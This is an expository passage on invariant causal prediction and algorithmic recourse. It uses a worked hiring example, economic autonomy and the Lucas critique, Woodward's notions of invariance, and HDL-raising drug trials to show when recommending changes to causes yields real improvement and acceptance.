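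Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020), in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, prove general versions of these results for sets whose invariance follows from the causal structure. If an environment acts directly on a cause of the outcome, every such set contains that cause. If it acts directly on an effect, no such set contains that effect or anything further downstream. The empty set is such a set exactly when no environment acts on anything upstream of the outcome.

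They use these results to choose experiments. A feature that appears in fewer than half of the invariant sets can't be upstream of the outcome, so experimenting on it won't help find causes. After the noise shift alone, the hiring employer has two invariant sets, the empty set and {C}. Training (C) appears in one of them and activity in neither, so the employer should experiment on training next, for example by paying for a course for some applicants. With the results of that experiment, the empty set is no longer invariant, and the method returns {C}.

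### What the guarantee requires

Above all, environments must not change the outcome's own equation, including the distribution of its noise term. If the courses get worse and each point of training adds only half a point of skill, all four relations in the table change, including the one between training and skill. With enough data, every subset of features then fails the test. A recession has the same effect on a lender's data.

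Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2018), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, expect the method to return an empty set when no subset of features passes the invariance test, which is uninformative but not false. Under Li and Goeman's convention, the intersection of no sets contains everything, so they would report every feature as a cause from the same data. An analyst therefore has to check that at least one subset passed before interpreting the result.

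Peters and colleagues also propose a weaker test for cases where the outcome's equation may have changed in a few unknown environments. The analyst sets a maximum number V of such environments, and a subset of features passes if it is invariant across all but V of the environments.

The basic method also assumes that no hidden variable influences both the outcome and its causes. If one does, and some technical conditions hold, Pfister and colleagues report a weaker guarantee. The returned features still influence the outcome, but possibly only indirectly.

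The analyst has some freedom in defining the environments, as long as the grouping doesn't depend on the outcome or on anything the outcome influences. For example, Peters and colleagues studied what causes pupils to obtain a bachelor's degree, using records of 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools. They treated pupils living within 10 miles of a four-year college as one environment and those living further away as another. Of the 8,192 subsets of 13 attributes, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Two influences were significant at the 90% level. A high achievement test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it. Of these, a pupil can act only on the test score. No experiment is available to check either finding.

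The method of Pfister and colleagues does not need labelled environments when the data are in time order, as an organisation's records usually are. It searches for relations that stay fixed over the whole period, regardless of when the features changed. The method still requires the outcome's equation to stay fixed.

### Changes that no past environment contains

{C, E} is invariant under the training shift. An employer whose applicants differ from year to year only in their training would fit the rule (x_C + x_E)/2 every year, with the same accuracy. But the rule fails for an applicant who raises her activity score herself.

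Once she sets X_E to 1, it no longer depends on her skill. If everyone with a training score of −1 did the same, whatever their earlier activity, their average skill would be −1, but the rule would predict 0 for all of them. This applicant's expected skill is −0.5, because her earlier activity score of 0 was a real sign of skill. Both figures are below the prediction, and the employer could not have found the error with any amount of data from the training shift.

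Bühlmann writes ℰ for the environments in the data and ℱ for a much larger set that also contains future ones, and points out that the method tests invariance only in ℰ. Recommending that people do something new adds an environment to ℱ. If no environment in ℰ changed activity directly, {C, E} passed only because the method never tested it against that kind of change.

The evidence for {C} is better in this respect. The employer recruited people who were already trained, so the distribution of training changed while the relation between training and skill stayed the same. That is closer to what happens when an applicant takes a course, although the two are equivalent only if nothing hidden influences both training and skill. An invariant set is therefore better evidence for a recommendation if past environments changed the feature that the person is going to change.

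### The price of using only causes

The employer could avoid the problem by scoring applicants on training alone. The rule would then be the same in every column of the table, but its error variance would be 1 instead of 0.5. If the employer accepts everyone with a predicted skill of at least 0, it misjudges 25% of applicants when it uses training alone and about 17% when it uses both scores.

The causes-only rule also disadvantages some applicants. Someone with little formal training who has taught herself to program might have a training score of −1 and an activity score of 3. If she earned that activity score through real work, she has a 92% chance of being qualified, but the rule rejects her and recommends a course. The applicant from the earlier examples now needs to raise her training by a full point instead of half a point.

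*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same trade-off with photographs of cows and camels. In one collection, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. In another, both figures are 70%. An invariant model ignores the background because the relation between background and animal varies across collections. Ignoring it is best if the next collection reverses the pattern completely, but loses accuracy whenever more than half of the animals are in their usual surroundings.

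In the hiring example we can calculate how large a shift has to be before the causes-only rule does better. A rule that puts weight w on activity and 1 − w on training has the error variance

(1 − w)² + w²v,

where v is the variance of U_E. With equal weights, this is 0.5 when v = 1 and exactly 1 when v = 3. So even if the employer never refitted its model after the noise shift, the old rule would predict skill as well as training alone does. Only when v exceeds 3 does the old rule do worse, and an employer that retrains always does better than training alone, as long as activity carries any information and nobody games it.

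The argument for using only the causes rests on the worst case. As v grows, the error stays at 1 for w = 0 and grows without limit for any other w. Bühlmann states the general result for linear models. Among all linear rules, the one based on the direct causes has the smallest worst-case error over all environments that leave the outcome's equation unchanged, however strongly they disturb the features. An organisation that expects only moderate disturbances gives up accuracy by using this rule.

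### Compromises for limited shifts

One compromise is to keep the effects of the outcome that no environment has disturbed. The resulting set, which Niklas Pfister and other statisticians call the stable blanket, leaves out any effect that an environment has acted on directly, along with everything downstream of that effect. The stable blanket is the smallest set of the remaining features that holds all their information about the outcome.

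Suppose the employer also gives applicants a coding test, and the score equals skill plus independent noise of variance 1. After the noise shift, the stable blanket consists of training and the test score. The best prediction is their average, which has an error variance of 0.5, half that of training alone. This set still works if online activity changes again, but it offers no protection if applicants start memorising the test questions, because nobody did that in the past.

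*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of an organisation that doesn't know which effects have shifted but has a few outcomes from the new environment. In its example, a model predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The new patients have different skin tones, which alters one symptom, and nobody knows whether the other has changed too. One candidate rule uses only the causes, and the other adds the symptom that may be unchanged. Both are fitted to the plentiful old data, so the new cases are needed only to choose between them.

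They prove that this works when the rules' errors in the new environment differ by more than about log(k)/n, where k is the number of candidate rules and n is the number of new cases. The result also requires plentiful old data and a feature distribution that has not shifted too far. If the difference in error is smaller, no algorithm can reliably match the better rule. Larger shifts produce larger differences, so knowing the causes helps most when the environment has changed a lot. In the hiring example at v = 3, the old rule and the training-only rule have the same error, so it doesn't matter which one the employer picks.

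Anchor regression, which Bühlmann reviews, assumes instead that shifts have a limited size. It uses an anchor, such as the period in which the data were collected, which is a variable from outside the system that affects the other variables. The method splits the prediction error into the part explained by the anchor and the rest, multiplies the first part by a number γ, and minimises the sum. With γ = 1 this is ordinary regression on the pooled data. A larger γ penalises rules more heavily if their errors vary with the anchor. For linear models, the resulting rule has the smallest worst-case error over shifts up to √γ times as large as those in the data.

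Suppose activity scores ran one point higher than usual in one period and one point lower in another, for everyone and regardless of skill. With weight w on activity, anchor regression minimises

(1 − w)² + w² + γw²,

which gives w = 1/(2 + γ). The weight is 1/3 for ordinary regression and 1/6 for γ = 4, which covers shifts of up to two points. The table compares the error variance of three rules.

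| Rule | No shift | Activity shifted by two points |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 4 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Training only | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This works well for prediction but is less useful to a person seeking advice, because the rule still rewards activity. With a weight of 1/6, the applicant with a training score of −1 needs an activity score of 5 to be accepted, and reaching it does not change her skill. The guarantee covers shifts of up to two points, but she would raise her activity score by five. Someone following a recommendation moves the feature as far as the rule requires, which can exceed a limit set for shifts in a population.

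Gu and colleagues propose a similar method, in which a single setting moves the rule from the most accurate one on the pooled data towards the causal one. The method adds a penalty to ordinary regression for each feature, and the penalty is larger for features that make predictions vary more between environments.

### Why the search often finds little

The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, and 25 features have more than 33 million. Analysts therefore usually select a few promising features first. In *Variance Minimization in the Wasserstein Space for Invariant Causal Prediction*, Martinet, Strzalkowski and Engelhardt (2022) warn that this step can discard real causes and keep other features. They replace the 2^p tests for p features with p tests, one for each feature. Each test checks whether some function that ignores the feature can leave errors with the same distribution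 in every environment. If no such function exists, the feature is a cause. However, each test requires a search over functions, and because it checks less than the original method does, it may identify fewer causes.

Gu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any non-empty invariant set exists is NP-hard, even with a linear model, two environments and exact knowledge of how all the variables vary together. An algorithm that always solved this problem in a time growing only polynomially with the number of features could also be used to solve many famous problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm. The problem stays hard even when there is only one solution. The proof concerns the worst case, and their own method is fast when the links between the features have a simple enough structure.

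The strict guarantee also limits what the method finds, especially when causes are highly correlated with other features. Li and Goeman give a simulated example with ten features, eight of them causes, in which the original method finds one cause at an error rate of 20%. They propose two weaker guarantees that reveal more. The first limits the expected share of false causes in the returned set. With it, the method can return seven features from the same data, five of them real causes. The second gives a minimum number of causes in a chosen set, for example that at least three of features 1, 4, 6 and 9 are causes, with 80% confidence. An organisation would then know that most of those features are worth acting on, but not which ones, so it couldn't use the result directly to advise someone to change a particular feature.

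### Tests on yeast genes

To test whether an invariant relation predicts the result of a new intervention, researchers need data from that intervention. Peters and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each had a different gene deleted. They treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the deletion strains as the other.

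They asked which genes influence which others. To predict the effect of deleting a gene, they left out the data from the strain with that deletion, along with about a third of the other strains, and then checked the prediction against that strain. A prediction that one gene influences another counted as correct if deleting the first pushed the second's activity into the highest or lowest 1% of its normal range. By this standard, a random guess is correct 9.2% of the time.

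The method made eight predictions that could be checked, and six were correct. Two methods that estimate causal graphs each got two of their eight strongest predictions right, and ranking pairs of genes by correlation got one or two of eight right, depending on the data used. None of these other methods did better than random guessing can by luck.

Eight predictions is a small sample, and the result depended on the settings. When the researchers loosened the requirement that the model fit the data well, the method made 21 predictions and got nine right. It also missed nearly all the real effects. At a rate of 9.2%, about 800,000 of the roughly nine million possible pairs meet the standard for a real effect. The method is cautious, as its guarantee requires, and in this test the few relations it found mostly held up under an intervention that was not in its data. Martinet and colleagues note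 that Nicolai Meinshausen and others used invariance in the same way to predict the effects of gene deletions in a 2016 study.

Deleting a gene is far more drastic than taking a course or paying off a credit card. But the test resembles a recommended change in the most important way here, because someone changed a feature and the researchers then measured what happened to another variable.

### Tests on records about people

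The best-known test on tabular data had discouraging results. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models that use only the causes of the outcome with models that use all features. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, such as predicting income, unemployment, diabetes and hospital readmission. Each dataset has natural groups, called domains, and they trained models on some domains and measured their accuracy on others.

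They sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly influences the outcome and is hard to explain as an effect of it. A wider "arguably causal" list adds features that plausibly influence the outcome, even if the outcome also influences them. For diabetes, they classed education and past smoking as causal, obesity as arguably causal, and high blood pressure as an effect. The causal lists were often very short, with four of 25 features for diabetes and five of 7,491 for deaths in hospital.

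In all 16 tasks, the models using every feature were the most accurate in both the old and the new domains, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, the models using the narrow causal list did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. The causal models' accuracy wasn't more stable either, and in seven tasks it fell significantly further in the new domain than the accuracy of the models using every feature. In all five tasks that had effect features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain, although models using only effect features did extremely badly there in two of the five.

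Nastl and Hardt ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it returned causes in only one. In the eight tasks with enough data, five newer methods that try to learn invariant relations did no better than ordinary models trained on the wider causal list. Nastl and Hardt also tested 500 random subsets of the features per task, and almost none did significantly better than the full set. The exceptions came from a task of predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly. In that task, leaving out the skill that the question tests, an obvious cause, improved accuracy in new domains.

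Nastl and Hardt argue that data like these rarely meet the theory's assumptions, but they don't claim to refute the theory. They argue that its supporters should now find real datasets on which the causal methods perform better, and point to two medical prediction problems where recent research suggests this may happen.

The hiring example suggests why models that use every feature could predict better so consistently. After the training shift, the rule with both scores has half the error variance of the causes-only rule and remains exactly right. After the noise shift, the old rule still ties with training alone. A feature's relation to the outcome has to change a great deal before dropping the feature improves predictions. Nastl and Hardt found the same in their own simulations.

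Their result, however, concerns prediction in different populations, not among people who changed a feature to get a better prediction. An employer can reasonably conclude that activity scores help it predict the skills of applicants from a new region, but not that an applicant who raises her activity score will be more skilled or that a later model will accept her.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, dispute the test's relevance to the theory. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps, they found that the relation between a feature and the outcome often changed most for features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, while it hardly changed for many of the others. A cause's relation to the outcome should be the more stable one, so they conclude that either the labels are wrong or hidden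 variables influence both the features and the outcome. In that case, the models using all features had an advantage because they included the stable ones.

They add a simulation in which the non-causal features reverse their relation to the outcome, and the causal model performs better. This proves little, because those features appear in the equation that generates the outcome, so the reversal changes that equation. The argument about the labels is stronger, but it also shows how hard the theory is to use, since Nastl and Hardt had research literature and expert advice to draw on, and an ordinary lender is unlikely to do better at deciding which features are causes.

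A third explanation involves only hidden variables. In *When Shifts Happen* (2026), Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues argue that a hidden variable often influences both the features and the outcome, and that its distribution differs between environments. Extra features that are neither causes nor effects can carry information about the hidden variable. They prove that adding such features makes the relation between the features and the outcome change less between environments.

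In new environments, boosted decision trees were 69.9% accurate with the narrow causal list, 76.7% with the wider list of plausible causes and 77.0% with all the features. An ordinary neural network was 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3% accurate with the same three sets. Most of the gain came from moving to the wider list, and the remaining features added little or nothing. In a separate comparison, a neural network trained in the ordinary way was 80.9% accurate in new environments, while invariant risk minimisation, a method for learning invariant relations, was 65.5% accurate.

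Even a model restricted to observed causes may not stay fixed if hidden variables affect both the features and the outcome. Suppose family wealth, which the employer doesn't record, raises both training and skill. The weight a fitted model gives to training then partly reflects wealth, and that part changes when applicants start to come from richer or poorer families. The employer would revise its rule and could reject someone who had taken the course it recommended, even though the course had made her more skilled.

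## Why changing a cause should keep working, and where the argument fails

In the hiring example, a rule that used both scores stayed accurate when applicants' training changed, but misjudged someone who raised her activity score on purpose. Economists faced the same problem in the mid-twentieth century, when they used relations fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. They concluded that a relation can guide action only if it still holds when someone intervenes in the system. The usual advice to change the causes of an outcome and leave its effects alone follows from this idea.

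### Autonomy

The economist Trygve Haavelmo explained the idea with a car. If someone drives it on a flat, dry road and records its top speed for each position of the accelerator pedal, the resulting relation can be very accurate. But it may fail as soon as any working part of the car changes, while the laws of friction still hold whatever happens to the engine.

Haavelmo called a relation autonomous if it would survive changes in the rest of the system. He treated autonomy as a matter of degree, where a relation is more autonomous if it holds in more of the structures that the system might plausibly have.

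A relation derived by combining several others fails whenever a change in one of them affects it, so it is usually less autonomous than they are, and never more. The employer's scoring rule is such a relation because it combines the equations for skill and activity, and it also depends on the size of the noise terms. The noise shift changed only the activity equation, yet the best rule became (3x_C + x_E)/4, while the relation between training and skill stayed the same.

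This reasoning assumes modularity, which means that one equation in a structural causal model can change while the others stay the same. The do-operator relies on the same assumption, because it replaces the equation for one feature and keeps the rest.

A relation can also last a long time without being autonomous, because nothing has happened yet that would break it. Haavelmo gave the example of an economist who estimates how demand for a product depends on its price, people's incomes and the cost of living. If all three happened to move along regular paths in the past, a formula that is not the true demand relation may fit the data just as well. That formula stops working when the price leaves its path, for example because a government changes the price.

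### Relations that depend on what people expect

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), explained why many economic relations have so little autonomy. These relations describe the choices of households and firms, which take government policy into account. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

One of the examples concerns inflation. Sellers see the price of their own product rise but can't tell at once whether all prices are rising. They produce more than usual when prices rise faster than they expected. If inflation has averaged π for years and follows no other pattern, output follows

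output = trend + k(inflation − π).

An economist who fits a line to those years finds that higher inflation goes with higher output. But if the government raises inflation permanently, sellers come to expect it, so π rises by the same amount and output returns to its trend. The number k also changes when the general price level becomes more erratic, because sellers then attribute more of any price rise to general inflation and respond to it less.

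The hiring example contains a relation of this type. The activity equation describes how much programmers post when they have no particular reason to post more, but they gain a reason once they learn that an employer rewards activity. The training equation describes how much people learn from courses, which depends far less on what the employer rewards. Lucas made a similar exception for changes in technology, which alter economic relations without anyone adapting to a policy.

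Lucas also accepted that the models of the time forecast well. Forecasters refitted them often, and when a model's recent predictions had all been too high, they lowered the next ones by the average error. This improved forecasts for the next few months but gave no evidence about what a new policy would do. Similarly, a lender that retrains its model every month may score next month's applicants accurately and still be wrong about what happens to a borrower who follows the model's advice.

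### Invariance under intervention, and stability

The philosopher James Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, made the notion of interfering with a system precise. An intervention on X, for the purpose of finding out whether X affects Y, has to meet four conditions:

1. It changes the value of X for the same person or thing, and the change in X is entirely due to it.
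2. The relation under test predicts that this change in X will change Y.
3. It affects Y only through X.
4. It is not correlated with other causes of Y.

Woodward's example is a barometer. Falling air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so the reading predicts the storm. If someone chooses a reading with a random number generator and drives a nail through the dial to hold it there, storms come as before, but the reading no longer predicts them.

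A relation is invariant under intervention if it still holds under at least some interventions on its own variables. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, explains why it matters which changes a relation survives. Two effects of a common cause stay correlated through many kinds of events, such as a change in the price of tea in China, but the correlation fails when someone intervenes on one of the effects.

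Invariance also holds only within a range. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far you stretch it, but only up to a point. Heating the spring or bending it out of shape also breaks the relation, so how you stretch it matters as well as how far.

In *Causation in Biology*, Woodward (2009) uses "stability" for a separate property, namely whether a causal relation still holds when background conditions change. A relation can be causal and have little stability. Woodward's earlier paper describes Eric Veblen's study of a conservative newspaper, the *Manchester Union Leader*, and New Hampshire elections between 1960 and 1972. A move from below-average to above-average coverage went with a 22% increase in the vote for the paper's candidate. Woodward accepts that this relation may be causal, but doubts that it would hold under a new owner who endorsed liberals.

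The table sets these ideas beside the statistical invariance that invariant causal prediction tests for.

| Term | What stays the same | Under which changes |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | One relation in a system | Changes in the system's other relations |
| Invariance under intervention | How one variable responds to another | Interventions on the variables in the relation |
| Stability | A causal relation | Changes in background conditions |
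| Statistical invariance | The distribution of the outcome given a set of features | Differences between the environments in the data |

An analyst can test only statistical invariance directly on past records, because the other three properties concern changes that may never have happened. The employer's equal-weight rule is statistically invariant when applicants differ only in their training, but it is not invariant under an intervention on activity.

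### Two ways to choose an action

Causal recourse looks for the cheapest action that will probably change the prediction, while improvement-focused recourse looks for the cheapest action that will probably change the outcome. In the notation of the 2025 paper on performative validity by König and colleagues, slightly simplified, the two are

causal recourse: minimise c(x, a) subject to P(L̂′ = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ q

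improvement-focused recourse: minimise c(x, a) subject to P(L′ = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ q.

x is the person's current profile, a is an action, c is its cost and q is the probability of success that the designer requires. L̂ is the model's decision and L is the real outcome, and each equals 1 when favourable. A prime marks a value after the action.

Causal recourse takes into account how features affect one another, like salary and savings in the earlier loan example. There, the link reduced the change the applicant needed, but a link can also increase it. Plečko and colleagues describe a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 would need 0.5 more income if her spending stayed the same. If she spends a share b of any extra income, she needs 0.5/(1 − b) more, which is 1 when b is 0.5. No raise is enough when b is 1 or more.

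The original version of causal recourse also includes a margin, which requires the average predicted score after the action to exceed 0.5 by a chosen number of standard deviations. This protects the person against uncertainty about how her action will change her features, but does not account for changes in the model.

The applicant in the hiring example has a training score of −1 and an activity score of 0, and given those scores her skill follows N(−0.5, 0.5). Causal recourse with no margin recommends either one more point of activity or half a point more training, whichever costs less, so it recommends activity whenever a point of training costs more than twice as much as a point of activity. Improvement-focused recourse never recommends activity, because activity does not affect skill. The amount of training it recommends depends on q. If her noise terms stay the same, she needs 0.5 more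 for a 50% chance of being qualified, 0.98 more for 75% and 1.66 more for 95%.

These figures require the full set of equations. If an organisation knows only which variables cause which, and no hidden variable influences several of them, it can estimate the average effect among people who share the features that the action does not affect. In an example from König and colleagues, who proposed improvement-focused recourse in 2022, this is the average effect of vaccination on people with the same zip code as a hospital visitor. The estimate from the full equations also takes her symptoms into account.

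They then show how improvement leads to acceptance. Let γ be the share of people taking the action whose real outcome is favourable afterwards, and suppose that the model's average score for these people is also γ. Let η be the share whose score exceeds the cut-off t. Scores above the cut-off are at most 1 and the others are at most t, so γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives

η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t).

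With a cut-off of 0.5, an action that works for 95% of people gets at least 90% of people accepted. If it works for only 50%, the bound is 0, so there is no guarantee.

König and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated datasets with known equations, in ten runs of 200 people each. In the three datasets where gaming was possible and easy, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse improved almost nobody's real outcome. In a simulated hiring dataset, both methods recommended changes only to the applicant's GitHub profile. In the dataset where every feature was a cause, causal recourse did improve real outcomes, but only for about half of the people, because it aimed at a 50% cut-off.

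The researchers also fitted other models of similar accuracy to the same data. These models were unlikely to accept people who had followed the advice of the two methods that target acceptance. Acceptance rates for improvement-focused recourse hardly changed, but the actions it recommended were more demanding. The test used unchanged data, simulated from equations the researchers knew, so it doesn't show what would happen in a recession or if the causal model were wrong.

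### The argument and its premises

The case for recommending changes to causes has four premises:

1. The feature is a cause of the outcome.
2. The action changes that feature, and changes other things only as a consequence.
3. When the organisation reassesses the person, the outcome depends on its causes in the same way as before.
4. The new model predicts the same outcome and does so accurately.

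If the first three premises are true, the person's real outcome has improved or become more likely to be favourable. If the fourth is also true, the new model's prediction should reflect the improvement, and she should be accepted. König and colleagues put this strongly, writing that improvement-focused recourse "is honored by any accurate classifier". But any of the four premises can fail in practice.

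### A hidden cause behind the feature

Family wealth, the hidden influence on both training and skill in the earlier example, can cause large errors. Suppose the employer scores applicants on training alone. Let wealth W follow N(0, 1), let training equal W plus noise, and let skill equal training plus W plus noise, where both noise terms have variance 1. Each point of training adds one point of skill, but the fitted model gives training a weight of 1.5 because applicants with more training also tend to come from richer families.

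The model predicts a skill of −1.5 for an applicant with a training score of −1. If she takes a course that raises her score to 0, the model predicts 0 and accepts her. Her expected skill is only −0.5, because the course did not change her family's wealth. Even if training had no effect on skill, the model would give it a weight of 0.5.

Retraining can then take away even the acceptance. If the next applicants come from poorer families and the average of W falls to −0.6, the refitted rule predicts a skill of 1.5x_C − 0.3 and requires a training score of at least 0.2. It rejects her because her score is 0, although the effect of training on skill has not changed. The causal relation here is invariant under intervention, but the statistical relation differs between the two groups of applicants.

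To prove that a model stays accurate when people act on causes, König and colleagues therefore assume that there is no hidden variable of this kind. They acknowledge that this assumption is hard to test and that organisations rarely have a causal graph.

### An action that raises only the measurement

A training score records what an employer can see, such as course certificates. In past data, people earned certificates by studying, so certificates predict skill and look like a cause of it. But someone who buys a certificate without studying raises their score and learns nothing.

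Whether a feature counts as a cause therefore depends on how people change it. A credit file that lists paid-off debts has the same problem if a borrower can clear one card by moving the balance to a lender that doesn't report it. Advice that names an action, such as taking a particular course, is safer in this respect than advice that names only a target value, which people can reach in ways that don't help.

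### The HDL drug trials

Medical researchers have spent heavily testing one recommendation of this kind, which is to raise HDL cholesterol, the cholesterol carried in the blood by high-density lipoprotein particles. In long-running population studies, each extra milligram per decilitre is associated with roughly 2 to 3% less risk of heart disease. Widely used risk calculators take HDL as an input feature and return a lower risk when it is higher.

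Several companies developed drugs that raise HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. Four large trials compared these drugs with a placebo in high-risk patients. The last two columns give the percentage of patients who had a major event, such as a heart attack, as each trial defined it.

| Trial and year of results | Drug | Patients | Rise in HDL | Events with drug | Events with placebo |
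|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILLUMINATE, 2007 | torcetrapib | 15,067 | 72% | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| dal-OUTCOMES, 2012 | dalcetrapib | 15,871 | 31–40% | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| ACCELERATE, 2017 | evacetrapib | 12,092 | 133% | 12.9% | 12.8% |
| REVEAL, 2017 | anacetrapib | 30,449 | 104% | 10.8% | 11.8% |

The dal-OUTCOMES trial is the cleanest test, because dalcetrapib had little effect on LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol. Patients started with an HDL level of about 42 milligrams per decilitre, and the drug raised it by about 11 more than the placebo did. The population studies link each extra milligram to 2% fewer events, which implies about a fifth fewer events on the drug. Patients on the drug had slightly more events than those on the placebo, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

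Torcetrapib harmed patients. Pfizer stopped the ILLUMINATE trial early, after 93 deaths among patients taking the drug and 59 among those not taking it. Besides raising HDL, the drug raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 mmHg, so it could affect the heart by a route that bypassed HDL. It was therefore not an intervention on HDL in Woodward's sense, and the trial alone can't show what raising HDL does.

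Anacetrapib reduced events by about 9% in the REVEAL trial, but it also lowered non-HDL cholesterol by 18%, which alone would produce about the same benefit. Niacin, an older drug that raises HDL, did no better. In the HPS2-THRIVE trial of 25,673 patients, 13.2% of those taking niacin with a drug to reduce its side effects had a major event, compared with 13.7% of those taking a placebo, a difference that could be due to chance.

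These results fit two explanations. Low HDL may go along with other things that damage the heart, such as obesity and smoking, without doing damage itself. Or HDL particles may protect the heart, but the amount of cholesterol in them may be only a rough measure of how well they do it. Either way, a patient who raised her HDL with one of these drugs would have gotten a better risk calculator score without the lower risk it implied.

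Exercise also raises HDL and protects the heart in other ways, so a patient who exercises to raise her HDL would benefit even if HDL did nothing. The recommended action would work, although the model would have wrongly attributed the benefit to HDL.

### Changed conditions and changed targets

An effect can be real and still depend on circumstances that later change. The blog post *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* uses the example of a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin, so that they grow up illiterate. Skin colour affects whether someone can read in that society, but not in one that teaches everyone.

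The effect of training on skill has similar limits. If the courses get worse, as in the earlier example, so that each further point of training adds only half a point of skill, the applicant has to raise her training by a full point to gain the half point she needs. Very large changes are also risky, as with the spring. König and colleagues' guarantee requires the person's new profile to lie within the range of profiles the organisation used to train its model, because no data supports the model or the estimated effect beyond that range.

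The fourth premise fails if the organisation changes what it predicts. Suppose a lender uses a model to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and advises her to pay off her credit card. She does so and becomes a safer customer. The lender then switches to a model that estimates profit. Someone who carries no balance pays no interest, so the change that raised her old score can lower her new one, even though every causal claim behind the advice was correct. Hiring is especially prone to this problem because being qualified has no fixed definition, and König and colleagues list vaguely defined targets among the open problems for their method.

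### When all four premises hold

The noise shift in the hiring example leaves all four premises true. Training is a cause of skill, and the applicant raised her training by taking a course. Skill depends on training as it did before. The new model, (3x_C + x_E)/4, still predicts skill as well as the two scores allow, but it rejects her, as the earlier calculation showed. The table gives the predicted skill for four versions of the applicant, and each rule accepts a prediction of at least 0.

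| What she did | Profile | Original rule | Rule after the noise shift | Training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 |
| Raised activity by 1 | (−1, 1) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Raised training by 0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Raised training by 1 | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The course raised her training by half a point, and her activity rose by half a point too, so any rule whose weights add up to 1, including both the old rule and the new one, gives her half a point more. Raising her activity directly gave her half a point under the old rule but only a quarter of a point under the new one.

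She fails because her starting position fell. Her activity score was a point higher than her training score, which counted in the original model as evidence that she was more skilled than her training suggested. The new model gives that evidence less weight, so without any change she would have dropped from −0.5 to −0.75. The premises guarantee what she gains from the course, but not that the gain will be enough, because the model also uses an effect of skill, and the meaning of that effect can change for reasons unrelated to her.

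A rule that uses only training avoids this problem because it is the same before and after the noise shift. An applicant who raises her training by 1 reaches the cut-off both times, and her chance of being qualified rises from 24% to 76%. However, the rule is less accurate than one that also uses activity, and it requires twice as much training from her.

König and colleagues suggest another solution, which is to judge people after the action by a forecast that uses both profiles:

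P(L′ = 1 | x′, x, do(a)),

where x′ is the profile after the action. An employer that did this would start from its first estimate of her skill, −0.5, made when activity was still a reliable sign. It would add the half point from the course and accept her at exactly 0. The same employer would not be misled by the applicant who raised her activity score, because it would know that she had set the score herself. This requires the employer to keep the old profile, know what she did and have the right equations.

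If the employer prefers to keep an ordinary model, it can recommend a larger change to the cause. The bound on acceptance holds whenever the model's average score for people who take the action equals the share who are really qualified. A model refitted after the noise shift also meets this condition, because the effect of training on skill has not changed and there is no hidden variable. If everyone had a training score of 1.64, 95% would be qualified, so at least 90% would be accepted under either rule. In fact, about 99% would be accepted under the original rule and more than 99.9% under the later one. The applicant would have to raise her training score by 2.64 points to reach 1.64, which is more than five times the increase needed under the original model.

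## What changes between advice and action

An applicant can follow correct advice and still fail, even if the model hasn't changed. In the hiring example, the applicant failed after the noise shift because the employer had refitted its model. Now suppose the employer keeps its original rule, which accepts anyone whose training and activity scores add up to at least 0. The applicant raises her training score by half a point, which should bring her exactly to the cut-off, and applies again a year later. During that year, her own circumstances may change, and so may conditions for everyone.

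The usual calculation ignores both possibilities, because it reuses her current noise terms to predict her features after the action. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes the underlying assumption that the actual and hypothetical worlds share the same background conditions. That makes sense for a question about the past, such as whether the employer would have accepted her last year if she had already taken the course. But a recommended change takes place in the future. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses the example of a driver in traffic, where the noise terms determine the route and the road conditions. Tomorrow's road conditions may differ from this morning's.

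### Keeping the noise or redrawing it

If the applicant's noise terms stay the same, her activity rises to 0.5, as in the earlier calculation, and the employer accepts her for certain. If both noise terms instead take fresh values from N(0, 1), her new activity score follows N(−0.5, 2). She needs at least 0.5, and the probability of reaching it is

1 − Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.24.

With fresh noise, she would have about an 8% chance even if she applied again without taking the course. The course triples her chance, but the advice implied certain success. For a 50% chance, she has to raise her training by a full point.

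Most people probably fall between these two extremes. Suppose a share s of the variance of each noise term comes from something permanent, such as talent, and the rest is redrawn each year. The gap between her activity and training scores was 1 this year, so next year it follows N(s, 2(1 − s²)). The table shows what this means for her.

| Share of the noise that is permanent | Chance of acceptance if she raises training by 0.5 | Rise needed for an even chance | Rise needed for a 90% chance |
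|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 1.00 | 1.91 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 0.75 | 1.53 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

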